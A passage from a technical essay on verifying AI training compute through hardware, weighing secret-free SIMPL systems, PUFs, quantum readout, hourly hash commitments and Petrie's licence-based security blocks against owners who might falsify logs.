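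Giving the attacker the complete internal state rules out devices that only look secret-free. Rührmair describes a chip that adds a short random number to each challenge, signs the two together with a private key and returns only the signature. A verifier has to try every possible random number to check the signature, so checking is slow even though the chip answers quickly. The chip looks like a SIMPL system from outside, but it fails the game because the attacker receives the private key.

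An attacker can impersonate the device by building an exact physical copy, a program that simulates it at least as fast as it runs, or a different machine that gives the same responses equally fast. Rührmair calls the third a functional clone. It may be the easiest to build, because it can use larger parts that are simpler to manufacture precisely.

### Identification with a Complex PUF

The procedure is the same as for arbiter PUFs, with a time limit added. The verifier sends $\lambda$ challenges whose responses it has already recorded, and accepts the device only if it returns the correct responses within $t_{\text{pred}}$.

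The time limit must be long enough for an honest owner:

$$t_{\text{pred}} \ge 2\,t_{\text{lat}} + \lambda\,t_{\text{meas}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{lat}}$ is the delay in each direction and $t_{\text{meas}}$ is the time the device takes to produce one response. The honest owner may be far away and has to measure the responses one after another. An impostor could sit beside the verifier and give each challenge to a separate computer, so the time limit has to be too short for an impostor to succeed even by spending all of it calculating.

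Consider the original optical PUF of 2002, a token about a centimetre across that Pappu and colleagues designed. Under somewhat optimistic assumptions, an attacker with 10 seconds would predict a response correctly with a probability of at most 13.3%. Suppose each measurement takes 0.1 seconds, messages take up to one second each way, and the verifier wants the chance of being fooled to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Then 35 challenges are enough, because

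$$0.133^{35} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-31} < 2^{-100} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-31}.$$

The honest owner needs 2 × 1 + 35 × 0.1 = 5.5 seconds, well within the limit. The calculation assumes that the attacker's successes on different challenges are independent and that the verifier requires every response to be correct. If the verifier tolerated five wrong responses to allow for noise, the attacker's chance would rise to about 2⁻⁷⁰, which is still negligible.

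An attacker could also spend the year recording responses. At ten per second, they would collect about 315 million. The token therefore needs at least 2.4 billion possible challenges, or the recorded responses alone would cover more than the 13.3% bound allows.

During use, neither the token nor the owner's equipment contains a secret. The verifier's list is still secret, as are the laser settings and responses while the verifier is recording them. An owner who had access to the token before the recording could add a thin coating that changes permanently wherever the laser hits it. After getting the token back, the owner could work out from the marks which challenges the verifier had recorded, measure the responses, and then answer from a table without the token.

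The list would also be slow to make. For the verifier to check a chip every hour for three years, it would need about 920,000 challenges, which would take 26 hours to record. By inference, recording lists for the example cluster's 10,000 chips would take one measuring machine 29 years, or 30 machines about a year.

### Identification with a SIMPL system

A SIMPL system does not need the list. The verifier makes up new challenges, sends them to the owner and times each response. It can calculate the correct responses afterwards with the public program. Neither side holds a secret, so the factory could measure and describe the device in front of both parties to a treaty. The verifier only needs assurance that the public description matches the device.

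The verifier could save time by calculating some responses in advance, but it would have to keep them secret until it used them, because an owner who obtained them could answer without the device.

| Device | Secret on the owner's side | Secret on the verifier's side |
|---|---|---|
| Chip that signs with a stored key | Private key | None |
| SRAM PUF that generates a key pair | Start-up pattern, rebuilt key and transistor differences | None |
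| XOR arbiter PUF | Delays and hidden answers | List of unused challenges and responses |
| Complex PUF | None during use | List of unused challenges and responses |
| SIMPL system | None | None |

The device only has to be faster than its imitators by a constant factor, $c$. Rührmair gives the example of a device that responds in 10 nanoseconds when the fastest imitation takes 20. No verifier could detect this difference over a network. But if each response determines the next challenge, the device can work through a long chain of challenges and return only the final response. The factor is still 2, but the device could now take one second and the imitation two.

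The necessary length of the chain depends on the network. If the device takes a total time $T$, an imitator takes at least $cT$. The honest response arrives after $T + 2t_{\text{lat}}$, so the verifier can separate the two only if

$$T \ge \frac{2\,t_{\text{lat}}}{c-1}.$$

With a delay of 50 milliseconds each way and $c = 2$, the device must run for at least 0.1 seconds, or 10 million rounds of 10 nanoseconds. If it were only 10% faster than its imitators, it would need at least 1 second, or 100 million rounds.

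Such long chains tolerate almost no noise, because one wrong response changes every challenge after it. If one response in 10 million were wrong, a chain of 10 million rounds would be free of errors only 37% of the time. Silicon PUFs make far more errors than that. Rührmair assumes that designers can correct errors but doesn't work out how. The device would presumably have to correct them within each round, which would use up some of its lead.

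A much larger speed gap wouldn't necessarily help, since the verifier also has to do the slow calculation. Some other uses do need one, such as Beckmann and Potkonjak's method for agreeing on a secret key, in which the owner searches through many challenges with the device and an eavesdropper has to simulate the same search. To keep the eavesdropper busy for 100 years, the owner would have to search for 5.3 minutes if the device were 10 million times faster than simulation, or almost nine hours if it were 100,000 times faster. Identification is easier because a correct answer is useless to an impostor after the time limit.

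### An owner with a data centre

In compute logging, the possible impostor owns some of the fastest computers in the world. Rührmair requires a SIMPL system to respond faster than any simulation of it, even one spread over many powerful machines. Applying this requirement to an AI data centre is an inference from the definitions.

Let $W$ be the number of operations needed to calculate a response, and $D$ the length of the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. With $p$ chips that each perform $r$ operations per second, and a time $\tau$ for a single operation, the calculation takes at least

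$$\max\left(\frac{W}{p\,r},\; D\,\tau\right).$$

Buying more chips reduces only the first term. The example cluster achieves about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so in 10 seconds it could do 4 × 10¹⁹. If a device is slow to simulate only because the calculation is large, simulating it would have to take more operations than that. Sending many challenges at once wouldn't help the verifier, since the owner could calculate the responses in parallel.

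A chain of 10 million rounds is different, because each round must finish before the next can start. Ten thousand accelerators would finish the chain no faster than one, unless they could divide up the work within each round. They could do that if a round consisted of adding up thousands of numbers, but not if it consisted of a few steps that depend on one another. Accelerators are also rather bad at such dependent steps, because they are built to do many things at once.

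A state could still build a special chip for the simulation, and it would have until the device's last day of service to do so. A SIMPL system built into an accelerator might have to stay faster than its imitators for three years, even as they moved to newer manufacturing processes.

The verifier's job is also harder because its computers are likely to be slower than the owner's. Suppose the device takes one second, the owner's best simulation takes two, and the verifier's computers are a thousand times slower than the owner's. Each check would take the verifier about 33 minutes. Checking 10,000 chips every hour would require more than 5,500 of its computers, while checking a random 1% of the responses would require about 56.

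The verifier would have less work to do if responses were hard to calculate but easy to check. Rührmair suggests a device whose behaviour follows known differential equations. The verifier could insert the response into the equations to see whether it fits, which is easier than solving them. The device could also report some internal measurements to speed up the check.

### Optical candidates

The estimate of 10 seconds for Pappu's token may not hold if the owner has a data centre. The token is linear, so the light leaving it is the sum of what each part of the incoming beam would produce alone. Light can enter a square centimetre in roughly a billion independent ways. This implies that an owner who had measured how each of these affects 100,000 camera pixels could calculate any response from a table of 10¹⁴ numbers. The example cluster could hold this table in its accelerators' memory and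 read it in a fraction of a second.

Measuring a billion patterns would take about three years at ten per second, but only a little over a day at 10,000 per second. The attack has not been demonstrated, and noise and tiny movements of the token might ruin the measurements. Still, someone would have to rule out the attack before relying on the token against an AI company or a state.

A smaller optical design is meant to be simulated. It has an array of lasers that can each be on or off, a scattering block, and an array of light sensors on the other side. Rührmair estimates that with 10,000 lasers and 10,000 sensors, the device could respond in nanoseconds, while a simulation would need about 100 million additions. The successful predictions of such compact devices' responses don't break a SIMPL system, because anyone is allowed to predict them slowly.

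But those additions are almost independent of one another. Together they multiply a list of 0s and 1s by a large table of numbers, which is the kind of calculation accelerators are built for. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, one accelerator could do the arithmetic in 0.1 microseconds. Reading the table from memory would take it tens of microseconds, but several accelerators could keep the table in the faster memory on their chips. A special circuit with enough adders might come close to the device's own speed, because it could sum 10,000 numbers in 14 successive steps by adding pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on.

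The obvious fix is to use a material in which light beams affect one another, so that the response is no longer a simple sum. Li, Miao and colleagues considered it an open question whether optical SIMPL systems could achieve this (*Practical Public PUF Enabled by Solving Max-Flow Problem on Chip*, 2016).

### Electronic candidates

Beckmann and Potkonjak's first public PUF sends signals through layers of logic gates. Small differences in delay create brief voltage glitches, and each layer can turn one glitch into several. In theory, the number of glitches grows exponentially with the number of layers, and a simulator has to keep track of them all. Li and colleagues object that real gates filter out very short glitches, so most would disappear before reaching the output, and the device's speed advantage over a simulator would be much smaller than in theory.

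They also reject the argument for a 2012 design made from memristors, components whose resistance depends on past current. Its designers based that argument on the matrix multiplications a standard circuit simulator performs, but many processors can share that work.

Li and colleagues wanted a problem that is hard to speed up with parallel computing and hard to approximate, so they chose maximum flow. The problem is to find how much water can flow from one point to another through a network of pipes with limited capacities. Their chip contains two networks of the same design, which carry electric current instead of water. Each point in a network connects to every other through a small circuit that limits the current, and manufacturing differences make the limits vary. A challenge selects where current enters and leaves and adjusts the limits, and the response shows which network carries more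 current.

In a network with $n$ points, the time the current takes to settle grows at most in proportion to $n$. The best algorithms Li and colleagues knew, including parallel and approximate ones, took at least about $n^2$ steps. From circuit simulations of up to 100 points, they estimated that a chip with 900 points would respond in one microsecond, while a workstation with a 2.93 GHz processor would take about a second. If the number of chained rounds equals the number of points, 190 points would be enough for a one-second gap. They did not report results from a manufactured chip.

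Noise would make the chain very unreliable. In simulations of 100-point chips, changes in temperature and supply voltage altered an average of 8.5% of the responses. If a 190-point chip had the same error rate, its chance of completing 190 rounds without an error would be about one in 20 million.

The shape of the network also appears to allow a shortcut. The maximum flow always equals the capacity of the narrowest cut, which is the set of connections with the smallest total capacity that separates the entry from the exit. In a network with 900 points, isolating either the entry or the exit cuts 899 connections, while every other division cuts at least 1,796. The narrowest cut will therefore be at the entry or the exit, unless a few connections carry far more than the rest.

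By inference, a simulator can skip the general maximum-flow problem. It can add up the capacities at each network's entry and exit, take the smaller sum for each network, and compare the two results. A modern processor can do the roughly 3,600 additions in about a microsecond, which is about as long as the chip takes. A longer chain wouldn't help, since the same shortcut would work in every round. A network with fewer and less even connections might avoid the problem, but the published speed estimates wouldn't apply to it.

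Rührmair describes another electronic design, an array of analogue cells that each exchange signals with their neighbours. Such arrays have outperformed digital computers by a factor of up to 1,000 on specialised tasks such as image recognition. This is weak evidence that they would outperform an accelerator, which is also highly parallel and does a lot of image recognition. Even the manufacturer might be unable to make two arrays with the same variations, which is an advantage against a powerful attacker.

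A modified form of SRAM may be the candidate best able to resist an attacker who uses a data centre to simulate the device. Its cells fail to store a new value when the supply voltage is too low. The device carries out a long series of reads and writes while the voltage changes. An ordinary computer simulating this has to work out whether each write would have succeeded, which takes extra time. Each step depends on earlier results, so adding more computers doesn't help, and the attacker is limited mainly by clock speed.

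But the advantage is small. Rührmair expects the design to defeat attackers with limited budgets, including those who use FPGAs, but leaves open whether it would defeat someone who can manufacture custom chips, as a state might.

### Quantum readout

Quantum readout keeps the challenge secret, so its security doesn't depend on the device responding faster than a computer can calculate the response. The verifier sends a pulse of light with a complicated shape but very few photons. An impostor who knows everything about the device still has to find out the pulse's shape before calculating the response, and quantum physics prevents anyone from copying the pulse or learning its full shape from so few photons. The genuine device produces the response by scattering the light, which doesn't require measuring the shape. The verifier then checks whether the returning light has the expected form.

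Goorden and colleagues demonstrated in 2014 that a device can identify itself without holding a secret, using a layer of white paint as the device. The paint's structure could be public, and a data centre would not help an impostor, because computation could not supply the missing information about the light shone on the paint. The impostor would instead need an optical machine that transforms the light in the same way as the paint without measuring it first, so the security still depends on how hard such a machine is to build.

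The method would be awkward in a data centre. The challenge can't be sent over the internet as ordinary data, so the verifier would need equipment nearby and an optical path to every device that preserves the pulse's shape. That could suit an inspector who visits the building, but hourly checks of 10,000 accelerators from another country would be much harder to arrange.

### What would fit in an accelerator

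Two maximum-flow networks with 900 points each would contain about 1.6 million connections, few compared with the tens of billions of transistors in an accelerator, so space is not the main obstacle. The modified SRAM would be even easier to fit, because accelerators already contain a lot of ordinary SRAM. The optical designs would need a laser, a scattering block and sensors inside or beside the package, and these would have to stay aligned as the package heated up and cooled down.

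No manufactured device yet has a speed gap that researchers have measured against accelerators and custom chips. More recent PUF research doesn't supply one. *InterPUF* and the security tests by Fei, Hu and colleagues, both from 2026, cover PUFs whose internal differences must stay secret.

Even a perfect SIMPL system would identify only itself. In the prediction game, the attacker has to give the device back, but the owner of an accelerator keeps the device. The owner could therefore connect the SIMPL system to a different machine and pass the verifier's challenges along, as long as the responses arrived in time.

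## Can a device without secrets vouch for a log entry?

Identification shows that a particular chip can answer challenges now, but it is not evidence about a log entry that arrives over the same connection. Before adding 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to a national total, the verifier needs evidence that that chip's measuring circuit produced the figure.

To vouch for a log entry, a device must make the entry depend on the object in a way that stops anyone from replacing the entry in transit. Rührmair's protocols do this without a secret. But the measuring circuit must also be the only thing that can use the object to authenticate entries. The protocols don't address this requirement because they are meant to protect the object's holder from impostors.

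### A key that lasts a second

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short number that a sender calculates from a message and a key. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation, and a different result means somebody changed the message. Normally both sides must keep the key secret for as long as they use it. Rührmair proposed in 2009 that a SIMPL system's responses to fresh challenges could supply new keys for each message.

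In the version that Rührmair published in 2011, a chip would authenticate a log entry as follows:

1. The chip sends the entry to the verifier.
2. The verifier replies with a group of random challenges.
3. The chip applies them to its SIMPL system, hashes the responses to get a key, calculates the entry's MAC and sends it back.
4. The verifier accepts the MAC only if it arrives within $c\,t_{\max} + t_{\text{MAC}}$. Here $t_{\max}$ is the device's longest response time, $c$ is its speed advantage over any imitation, and $t_{\text{MAC}}$ is the time it takes to make the key and the MAC.
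5. The two sides repeat steps 2 to 4 with new challenges, and so with new keys, as often as the verifier wants.
6. The verifier calculates the correct responses with the public simulation program, derives the keys and checks the MACs.

Substituting a lower figure requires a MAC for it, which requires the key and therefore the device's responses. Simulating the device produces the right key, but only after the deadline. By then it doesn't matter who knows the key, because the verifier won't accept another MAC made with it. The device therefore only has to be faster than any simulation of it while the protocol runs.

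The 2009 version takes a single exchange. The verifier sends all the challenges at once. The chip derives several keys from the responses and returns the entry with one MAC per key.

In the 2011 version, the time limit applies to a whole group of challenges. A device that is twice as fast as its imitators can therefore measure at most two responses in a row, which gives only two bits, too few for a useful key. Rührmair again solves this by chaining the challenges together and using the last responses as the output. For example, the last 128 responses in a one-second chain of 100 million could form the key.

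Noise does more harm here than in identification, where the verifier can accept a few wrong responses. One wrong bit changes the whole hash and therefore the key. If 1% of responses were wrong, a key made from 128 separate responses would be correct only 28% of the time. Rührmair lets the verifier accept a few wrong MACs, but the chip would still have to correct most errors before it hashed the responses.

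### Why this is not a signature

The verifier has to be online when the chip authenticates the entry, because it must send unpredictable challenges and time the chip's replies. By contrast, anyone can check a digital signature years later without having been involved in making it.

It seems to follow that the exchange also convinces only the party that ran it, because an hour later the verifier can calculate every key by simulation and could invent a complete record of an exchange about any entry. If one state accused another on the basis of such a record, a third state couldn't tell whether it was genuine. Under a treaty, observers from both sides would have to witness the timing of the exchange, or each state would have to run its own exchanges.

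Using a log entry's hash as the challenge and publishing the response as a signature would not prove that the device produced it. A reader could later simulate the device to check the response, but nobody would have timed it, so a computer could have spent all night calculating it.

A signature on a log entry should resist forgery for at least the three years an accelerator might be in service. If an imitation takes $c$ times as long as the device to produce a signature, the device must spend $3/c$ years on each one. With a factor of 2, that is 18 months. Signing an entry every hour would require a factor of more than 26,000. The known candidates offer gaps of seconds or minutes at best between the device and an imitation.

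Even a much faster device would not be enough, because a reader who checks a response by calculating it could also calculate the response for a false entry. If forging a signature takes three years, checking one takes at least as long. Signatures would need a device whose responses take years to calculate but only moments to check. Rührmair's idea of a device that follows known differential equations would make checking easier, but nobody has built one with a gap of years between calculating a response and checking it. An American patent, *Digital signatures*, describes how to generate and verify signatures with public PUFs, another name for SIMPL systems, but it is not evidence that a device with the necessary gap exists.

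Rührmair found a similar limit in a SIMPL-based commitment, in which one party fixes a bit now and reveals it later. The party can change the bit if it has time to simulate one more response, so it must reveal the bit almost immediately. A hash commits its maker for much longer, so it is better for a log.

### Records that nobody checked at the time

Suppose the example cluster runs for 17 days with no outside connection, and its owner then hands over the log. On day 18, an inspector asks each chip to authenticate its 417 entries. This would show that the chips are present and that whoever controls them endorses the entries now. It would not show how old the entries are, because the chips could also authenticate a log the owner had rewritten the night before.

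The logging circuit could keep the entries in memory that nothing else can write to. The inspector would then have to rely on that memory, because the authentication on day 18 would show only which chip the log came from.

Regularly depositing the log's latest hash with the verifier during the run avoids this problem. The chip then needs to authenticate each hash only when the verifier receives it, because the verifier's archived copy provides the lasting evidence that a signature otherwise would. Owners who refuse to connect their clusters to the internet could let the verifier place a terminal inside the building.

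### The owner has the real device

In Rührmair's protocols, a person called Alice holds the SIMPL system and uses it to authenticate her messages. In compute logging, the owner has Alice's role. The protocols prevent others from sending messages in Alice's name, but they don't prevent her from lying.

The definition of a secure SIMPL system limits the total time the attacker can spend with the device and assumes that the attacker's access has ended before the challenge arrives. Rührmair had mobile devices in mind, which an attacker might get hold of only briefly. An accelerator's owner has it for its entire working life, including when the verifier sends a challenge.

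Under these definitions, an owner could cheat without imitating the device. Anyone who holds a SIMPL system can apply challenges to it and read the responses. The owner could write a false entry on an ordinary computer, pass the verifier's challenges to the real device, derive the key from its responses and return a valid MAC. The device could be in another building or another country. If the device takes one second to respond and an imitation takes two, the owner has several tenths of a second to spare, enough to send data to the other side of the world and back.

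A conventional chip signs with a secret key that only its security module can read. This prevents impostors from signing and means that anyone who wants a signature has to go through the module. A SIMPL system prevents impersonation without a secret, but anyone who can reach it can use it, so something else has to control access.

### A path that only the logging circuit can use

Connecting the SIMPL system to the outside only through the logging circuit would fix this. Engineers call a PUF behind such a circuit a controlled PUF. The circuit would accept a random number from the verifier but take the log entry only from its own counter.

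Closing the path isn't quite enough if the chip makes a MAC key. In the one-second example, the verifier might set a deadline of 1.5 seconds. With a network delay of 0.05 seconds each way, about 0.4 seconds would remain after the device finished. An owner who could read the key from the chip in that time could use it to authenticate a false entry.

The circuit can avoid this by making the entry part of the challenge. Let $x_n$ be the verifier's random number for hour $n$ and $h_n$ the latest hash in the log's chain. The circuit starts the SIMPL system with

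$$C_n = \text{Hash}(x_n,\, h_n)$$

and sends back $h_n$ and the final response, with no MAC and no key. An owner who could watch every wire would learn nothing useful, because the response fits only the true hash. To authenticate a false one, $h'_n$, the owner would need the response to $\text{Hash}(x_n, h'_n)$, and would have to make the device calculate it. This design is an inference from the definitions, and nobody appears to have built it.

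The scheme would then depend on the integrity of the circuit instead of a secret. Measuring the chip's power use or photographing its emissions would no longer help the owner cheat. To falsify entries, the owner would have to change the circuit, take over its wires or make it malfunction. This interference would have to continue for as long as the false entries did, whereas a thief could copy a key once and close the chip again. Inspectors would therefore have more time to notice.

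Some attacks would still leave no mark. If the logging circuit ran flawed firmware, the owner might be able to insert an entry through software. A small fixed-function circuit would be safer but less flexible. Fault injection might also make the circuit load the wrong number or skip a count.

The owner could also leave the logging unit intact and connect it to an idle accelerator. The unit would then send genuine entries about the wrong chip. To prevent this, the counter and the SIMPL system would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, or at least in the same sealed enclosure.

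The factory also needs access, because it has to measure the SIMPL system to publish its description. It would then have to disable the measuring connection permanently, and the other side of a treaty would want to confirm that it had done so.

Rührmair suggests covering a circuit with a SIMPL system that changes if anyone breaks through it. A trusted authority would sign a certificate that contains the SIMPL system's description and states what the circuit beneath it does. When the device later identified itself, the verifier could conclude that the cover was intact and the circuit still worked as certified. The authority would need a signing key but could keep it far from the device's owner. An intact cover would not reveal a design flaw that lets the owner control the circuit through its ordinary connections.

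### Committing the log every hour

With a closed path, the example cluster of 10,000 chips could commit its logs as follows:

1. Once an hour, the verifier sends each chip a new random number.
2. The logging circuit finishes the hour's entry, adds it to the hash chain and combines the new hash with the random number to get the challenge.
3. The SIMPL system runs for one second, and the chip returns the hash and the final response.
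4. The verifier rejects late replies and stores the hashes of the others with their arrival times.
5. It simulates some or all of the runs to check the responses.

Each exchange takes two messages, so the cluster would send and receive a total of 20,000 messages an hour, or 8.3 million over the 17 days. If each exchange carries a 32-byte random number, a 32-byte hash and a 16-byte response, the traffic comes to about 0.8 megabytes an hour, not counting network overhead. If the verifier spread its requests evenly, it would contact about three chips per second.

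Checking the responses takes much more computing than sending them. The run would produce 4.2 million responses, and the slow computers assumed earlier would need 33 minutes to simulate each one, so the verifier might check only a random 1%. If the owner made up the responses of 1,000 chips for one hour, a 1% sample would include at least one made-up response more than 99.99% of the time. If the owner made up one chip's responses for the whole run, the chance would be 98.5%. The verifier must choose the sample after the responses arrive, so that the owner can't find out which ones will be checked and answer only those correctly.

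A terminal inside the data centre would reduce the work. With a connection delay of 0.1 milliseconds each way, the SIMPL system could run for one millisecond instead of one second. Each simulation would then take two seconds, and six computers could check every response, instead of more than 5,500. Noise would also matter less. If one response in 10 million were wrong, a chain of 100,000 responses would be error-free 99% of the time, whereas a chain of 100 million almost never would be.

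However, the terminal would be in the owner's building, so the owner could attack it. Slowing its clock would give imitations time to finish, and predicting its random numbers would let the owner calculate responses in advance. Inspectors might therefore have to bring the terminal with them or keep it in a room they control.

### What the owner could still rewrite

An owner who decided to change the log after the fact, for example after hearing about an inspection, could alter only the current hour. That hour covers at most 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip, or 1.4 × 10²² for the cluster, which is 0.24% of the run. With daily commitments, the owner could alter up to 5.8% of the run.

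These limits constrain only an owner who decides later to change an entry. An owner who can falsify an entry before its first commitment can do so every hour and understate the compute used in the whole run. More frequent commitments wouldn't help, because each false entry would still reach the verifier on time and with a correct response. Only a sound counter and a closed path would prevent this.

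Missing commitments are another problem, because a network or chip can fail without anyone cheating. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could regularly send an "all OK" signal and that someone should investigate any that miss one. An hourly commitment could serve as this signal. A treaty could also count every missing hour as an hour at full speed, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for a chip in the example. That is two and a half times what the chip normally does in an hour, so the owner would gain nothing by faking a connection failure.

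The verifier would need a similar rule for genuine errors. If 1% of honest runs failed, 100 chips would return a wrong response in any given hour, and a verifier checking a 1% sample would find only about one of them. It could then check that chip every hour for a day, since noise would rarely spoil several runs in a row but an imitation would keep failing.

### Keys that exist only briefly

A chip could use its SIMPL system once a day and rely on a temporary key in between. The key would be a secret while it existed, so these designs are key-free only in that they store no key permanently.

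The temporary key can't come straight from the SIMPL system's responses, because anyone could calculate it a few seconds later by simulating the system. Rührmair therefore combines message authentication with the Diffie–Hellman method, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a public connection. The chip picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, and the verifier picks $b$ and sends $g^b$, where $g$ is a public element of a suitable mathematical group. Both can then calculate $g^{ab}$, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly do. The SIMPL system authenticates the chip's message, so an impostor can't take the chip's place. In Rührmair's version, the other party has a SIMPL system too, but a verifier with a secure building could sign its messages with an ordinary digital signature instead.

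The chip could use the shared key to make MACs for 24 hourly entries and then erase it. The verifier would then have to simulate about 180,000 runs over the 17 days instead of 4.2 million, and about 230 computers could check them all. Erasing the key protects earlier entries from forgery, because someone who opens the chip later won't find the key. But an owner who reads the key while it exists can forge the rest of that day's entries.

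Alternatively, the chip could generate a new pair of signing keys each day and have the SIMPL system authenticate only the public key. The entries would have signatures that an inspector could check offline months later. The verifier would still need to be online briefly each day, and a third party would have to trust the verifier's record of that day's public key. As with a stored key, someone who stole the private key could backdate entries, unless the verifier already had the hashes of the real ones.

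Petrie and Aarne propose a similar arrangement for traffic between accelerators, in which fast temporary keys protect the data and the chip occasionally uses its permanent private key to sign a hash of earlier hashes. This limits the damage if another device that shares a temporary key is compromised. Presumably, a SIMPL system could authenticate that hash instead, so the chip would no longer need the permanent key.

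*Autonomous Secure Remote Attestation* (van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that keeps a physical secret but is meant to remain secure even if an attacker can observe everything that exists in digital form. The scheme hides temporary signing keys with a silicon PUF. Each signature needs only part of a signing key, and the message determines which part.

An older scheme by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport illustrates the principle. The signer creates two secret numbers for each bit of a message's hash and publishes the hashes of all these numbers. To sign, it reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Someone who sees the revealed numbers can't sign a different message, because that would require at least one of the unrevealed numbers. If the unrevealed numbers stay hidden in a PUF, an attacker who watches the chip's digital signals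 learns only what the signature reveals. An attacker who can measure the PUF itself could still recover the unrevealed numbers.

| Design | Digital secret in the chip | How long it exists | What an owner who reads it can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored key | Private key | Years | Every entry until the verifier rejects the key |
| SIMPL system with MACs | Key for one exchange | Under a second | The current entry, if the owner acts before the deadline |
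| SIMPL system with a daily shared key | MAC key | Up to a day | The rest of that day's entries |
| SIMPL system with a daily signing key | Private key | Up to a day | That day's entries, except those the verifier has already fixed |
| PUF with partial signing keys | Part of a key | While the chip signs | Nothing, if the rest of the key stays hidden |
| Entry built into the challenge | None | – | Nothing |

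How much a daily key helps depends on how quickly someone can steal it. If a team could steal accelerators' keys as quickly as *TEE.fail* extracted keys from servers' main processors, it could copy all the cluster's stored keys in 13 days and use them for years. With daily keys, 13 teams would have to work around the clock for as long as the cheating lasted, and on average they would reach each key only halfway through its day. A company would have trouble keeping such an operation secret, but a state probably could.

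## Could whoever licenses the chips keep the log instead?

A chip needs a secret to sign a statement, but only a public key to check someone else's signature. The designs above need signing keys or unusual physical objects because they require the chip to prove something to a distant verifier. If a chip instead runs only while it has fresh permission from an outside issuer, the issuer does the signing and can keep a list of everything it allowed.

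CNAS proposed such "operating licenses" for data-centre AI chips in January 2024 and compared them to the product licences that unlock paid software. The idea is also known as offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, designed a version that a manufacturer could add to existing accelerators with a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about a week. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and halts at zero until it gets another licence.

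The chip must also record which licences it has used, in memory that its owner can't reset. Otherwise, the owner could use one licence forever. Fuses can't be reset, but Petrie estimates that current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Alternatively, the chip could send a random number with each request and accept only a licence for that number. A more secure design published in 2025 builds on this.

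### Thousands of small switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each new accelerator. Each block controls something simple that the chip can't do without, such as additions or a switch that sends data left or right. The blocks work independently:

1. When the power comes on, every block has an allowance of zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
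2. Each block generates a random 128-bit number to use once. The chip passes these numbers to the issuer, probably through the owner.
3. The issuer signs a licence for each number with its private key.
4. Each block checks its licence with a public key that is built into the circuit, and raises its allowance if the signature is valid.
5. The block subtracts one from its allowance for every operation it performs, and stops working at zero.

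The issuer stops a chip by withholding its next licence. An "off" signal would be less reliable, because it might never reach a shielded chip in an unknown location.

This block is secret-free by the definitions used so far, because an owner who knows its public key, its allowance and all its past random numbers still can't sign a licence. Replacing the public key would defeat the block, so it depends on the integrity of its circuit, as the closed path in the previous section does.

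A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and a random number generator needs fewer than 100. Together they take about 40,000 transistors per block, so ten thousand blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100.

An old licence would work again if a block happened to draw a number that the issuer had already signed. Petrie assumes 36 trillion earlier licences, which is about what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two licences a day. The chance that a new number matches any of them is

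$$\frac{36 \times 10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 10^{-25}.$$

The chance that any two of the 36 trillion numbers match is only about 2 × 10⁻¹², and a match would free just one block on one chip.

The traffic is larger but manageable. Petrie estimates that each chip would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, enough for roughly 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. The example cluster of 10,000 chips would then send 1.6 gigabytes every 12 hours, and the issuer would have to sign about 2,300 licences per second.

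Owners might object to sending so much random data, because encrypted data looks the same. Petrie acknowledges that this could worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. If somebody had tampered with the chips' design, the cluster could leak 3.2 gigabytes of data a day in place of the random numbers. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example run takes up 200 gigabytes, so all of it could leak in about two months. Another version of the block combines a fixed block number with a counter instead of using random numbers. The owner could predict those numbers, so nobody could hide data in them.

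### The licence record as an upper bound

Although Petrie designed the blocks as an off-switch, the issuer's list of licences would also limit how much computation the chips could have done. This use of the list is an inference from the design. If $N$ chips can each perform $r$ operations per second, and each has a licence for a time $t$, then together they can do at most

$$C_{\text{max}} = N\,r\,t.$$

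If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10,000 chips can perform 4.3 × 10²³ operations during a 12-hour licence period. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 231 periods, or nearly four months. If the issuer had granted only 100 periods, the run could not have taken place on those licences.

The example run takes 417 hours, or 35 periods, so the record would give the same loose bound as the chip-hours did, 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Licences that count operations would give a tighter bound, because an allowance would last longer on a chip that worked more slowly. The 2025 blocks count operations, though each counts only those it controls. The 2024 design counts clock cycles, which pass at much the same rate whether the chip is busy or waiting for data.

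A random number doesn't show which chip it came from, so an owner could present a hidden chip's requests as those of a declared chip. But the declared chip would then have no licence, so the total would still be an upper bound. This is a major advantage over records kept on the chip, because a hidden cluster with security blocks would stop working unless it got licences through somebody, which would add to the total.

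The record would not cover any chips without the blocks, including all of the 20.2 million accelerators in Epoch AI's count. Petrie notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace older chips. *5 Plan A scenarios*, a post on possible international agreements, suggests that governments might have to collect the existing chips.

The record also can't show how much of its allowance a chip used or what it did. A cluster with licences for 17 days might have trained a model, answered customers' questions or sat idle. Finding out would require the kinds of measurement described earlier.

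Crashes would loosen the bound. A block's allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, so the owner needs new licences after every restart. The issuer would have to count both the old and the new licences in full, because the owner might have faked the crash to get licences for hidden chips. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, the example run would be interrupted about 150 times. If the owner had to switch off the whole cluster each time, the record would cover 185 periods instead of 35, and the bound would rise to 8 × 10²⁵ operations. With one-hour licences, the same crashes would raise the bound by only 36%, but the issuer would have to sign at least 12 times as many licences during normal operation.

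### Reporting use without signing

The same asymmetry might let a chip report its actual use without a signing key. Each block would send its operation count and the chip's number along with the random number. The issuer would sign all three, and the block would accept the licence only if they matched its own values. If the owner lowered the count on the way to the issuer, the block would reject the resulting licence, so the owner would have to pass on the true figures to keep the chip running.

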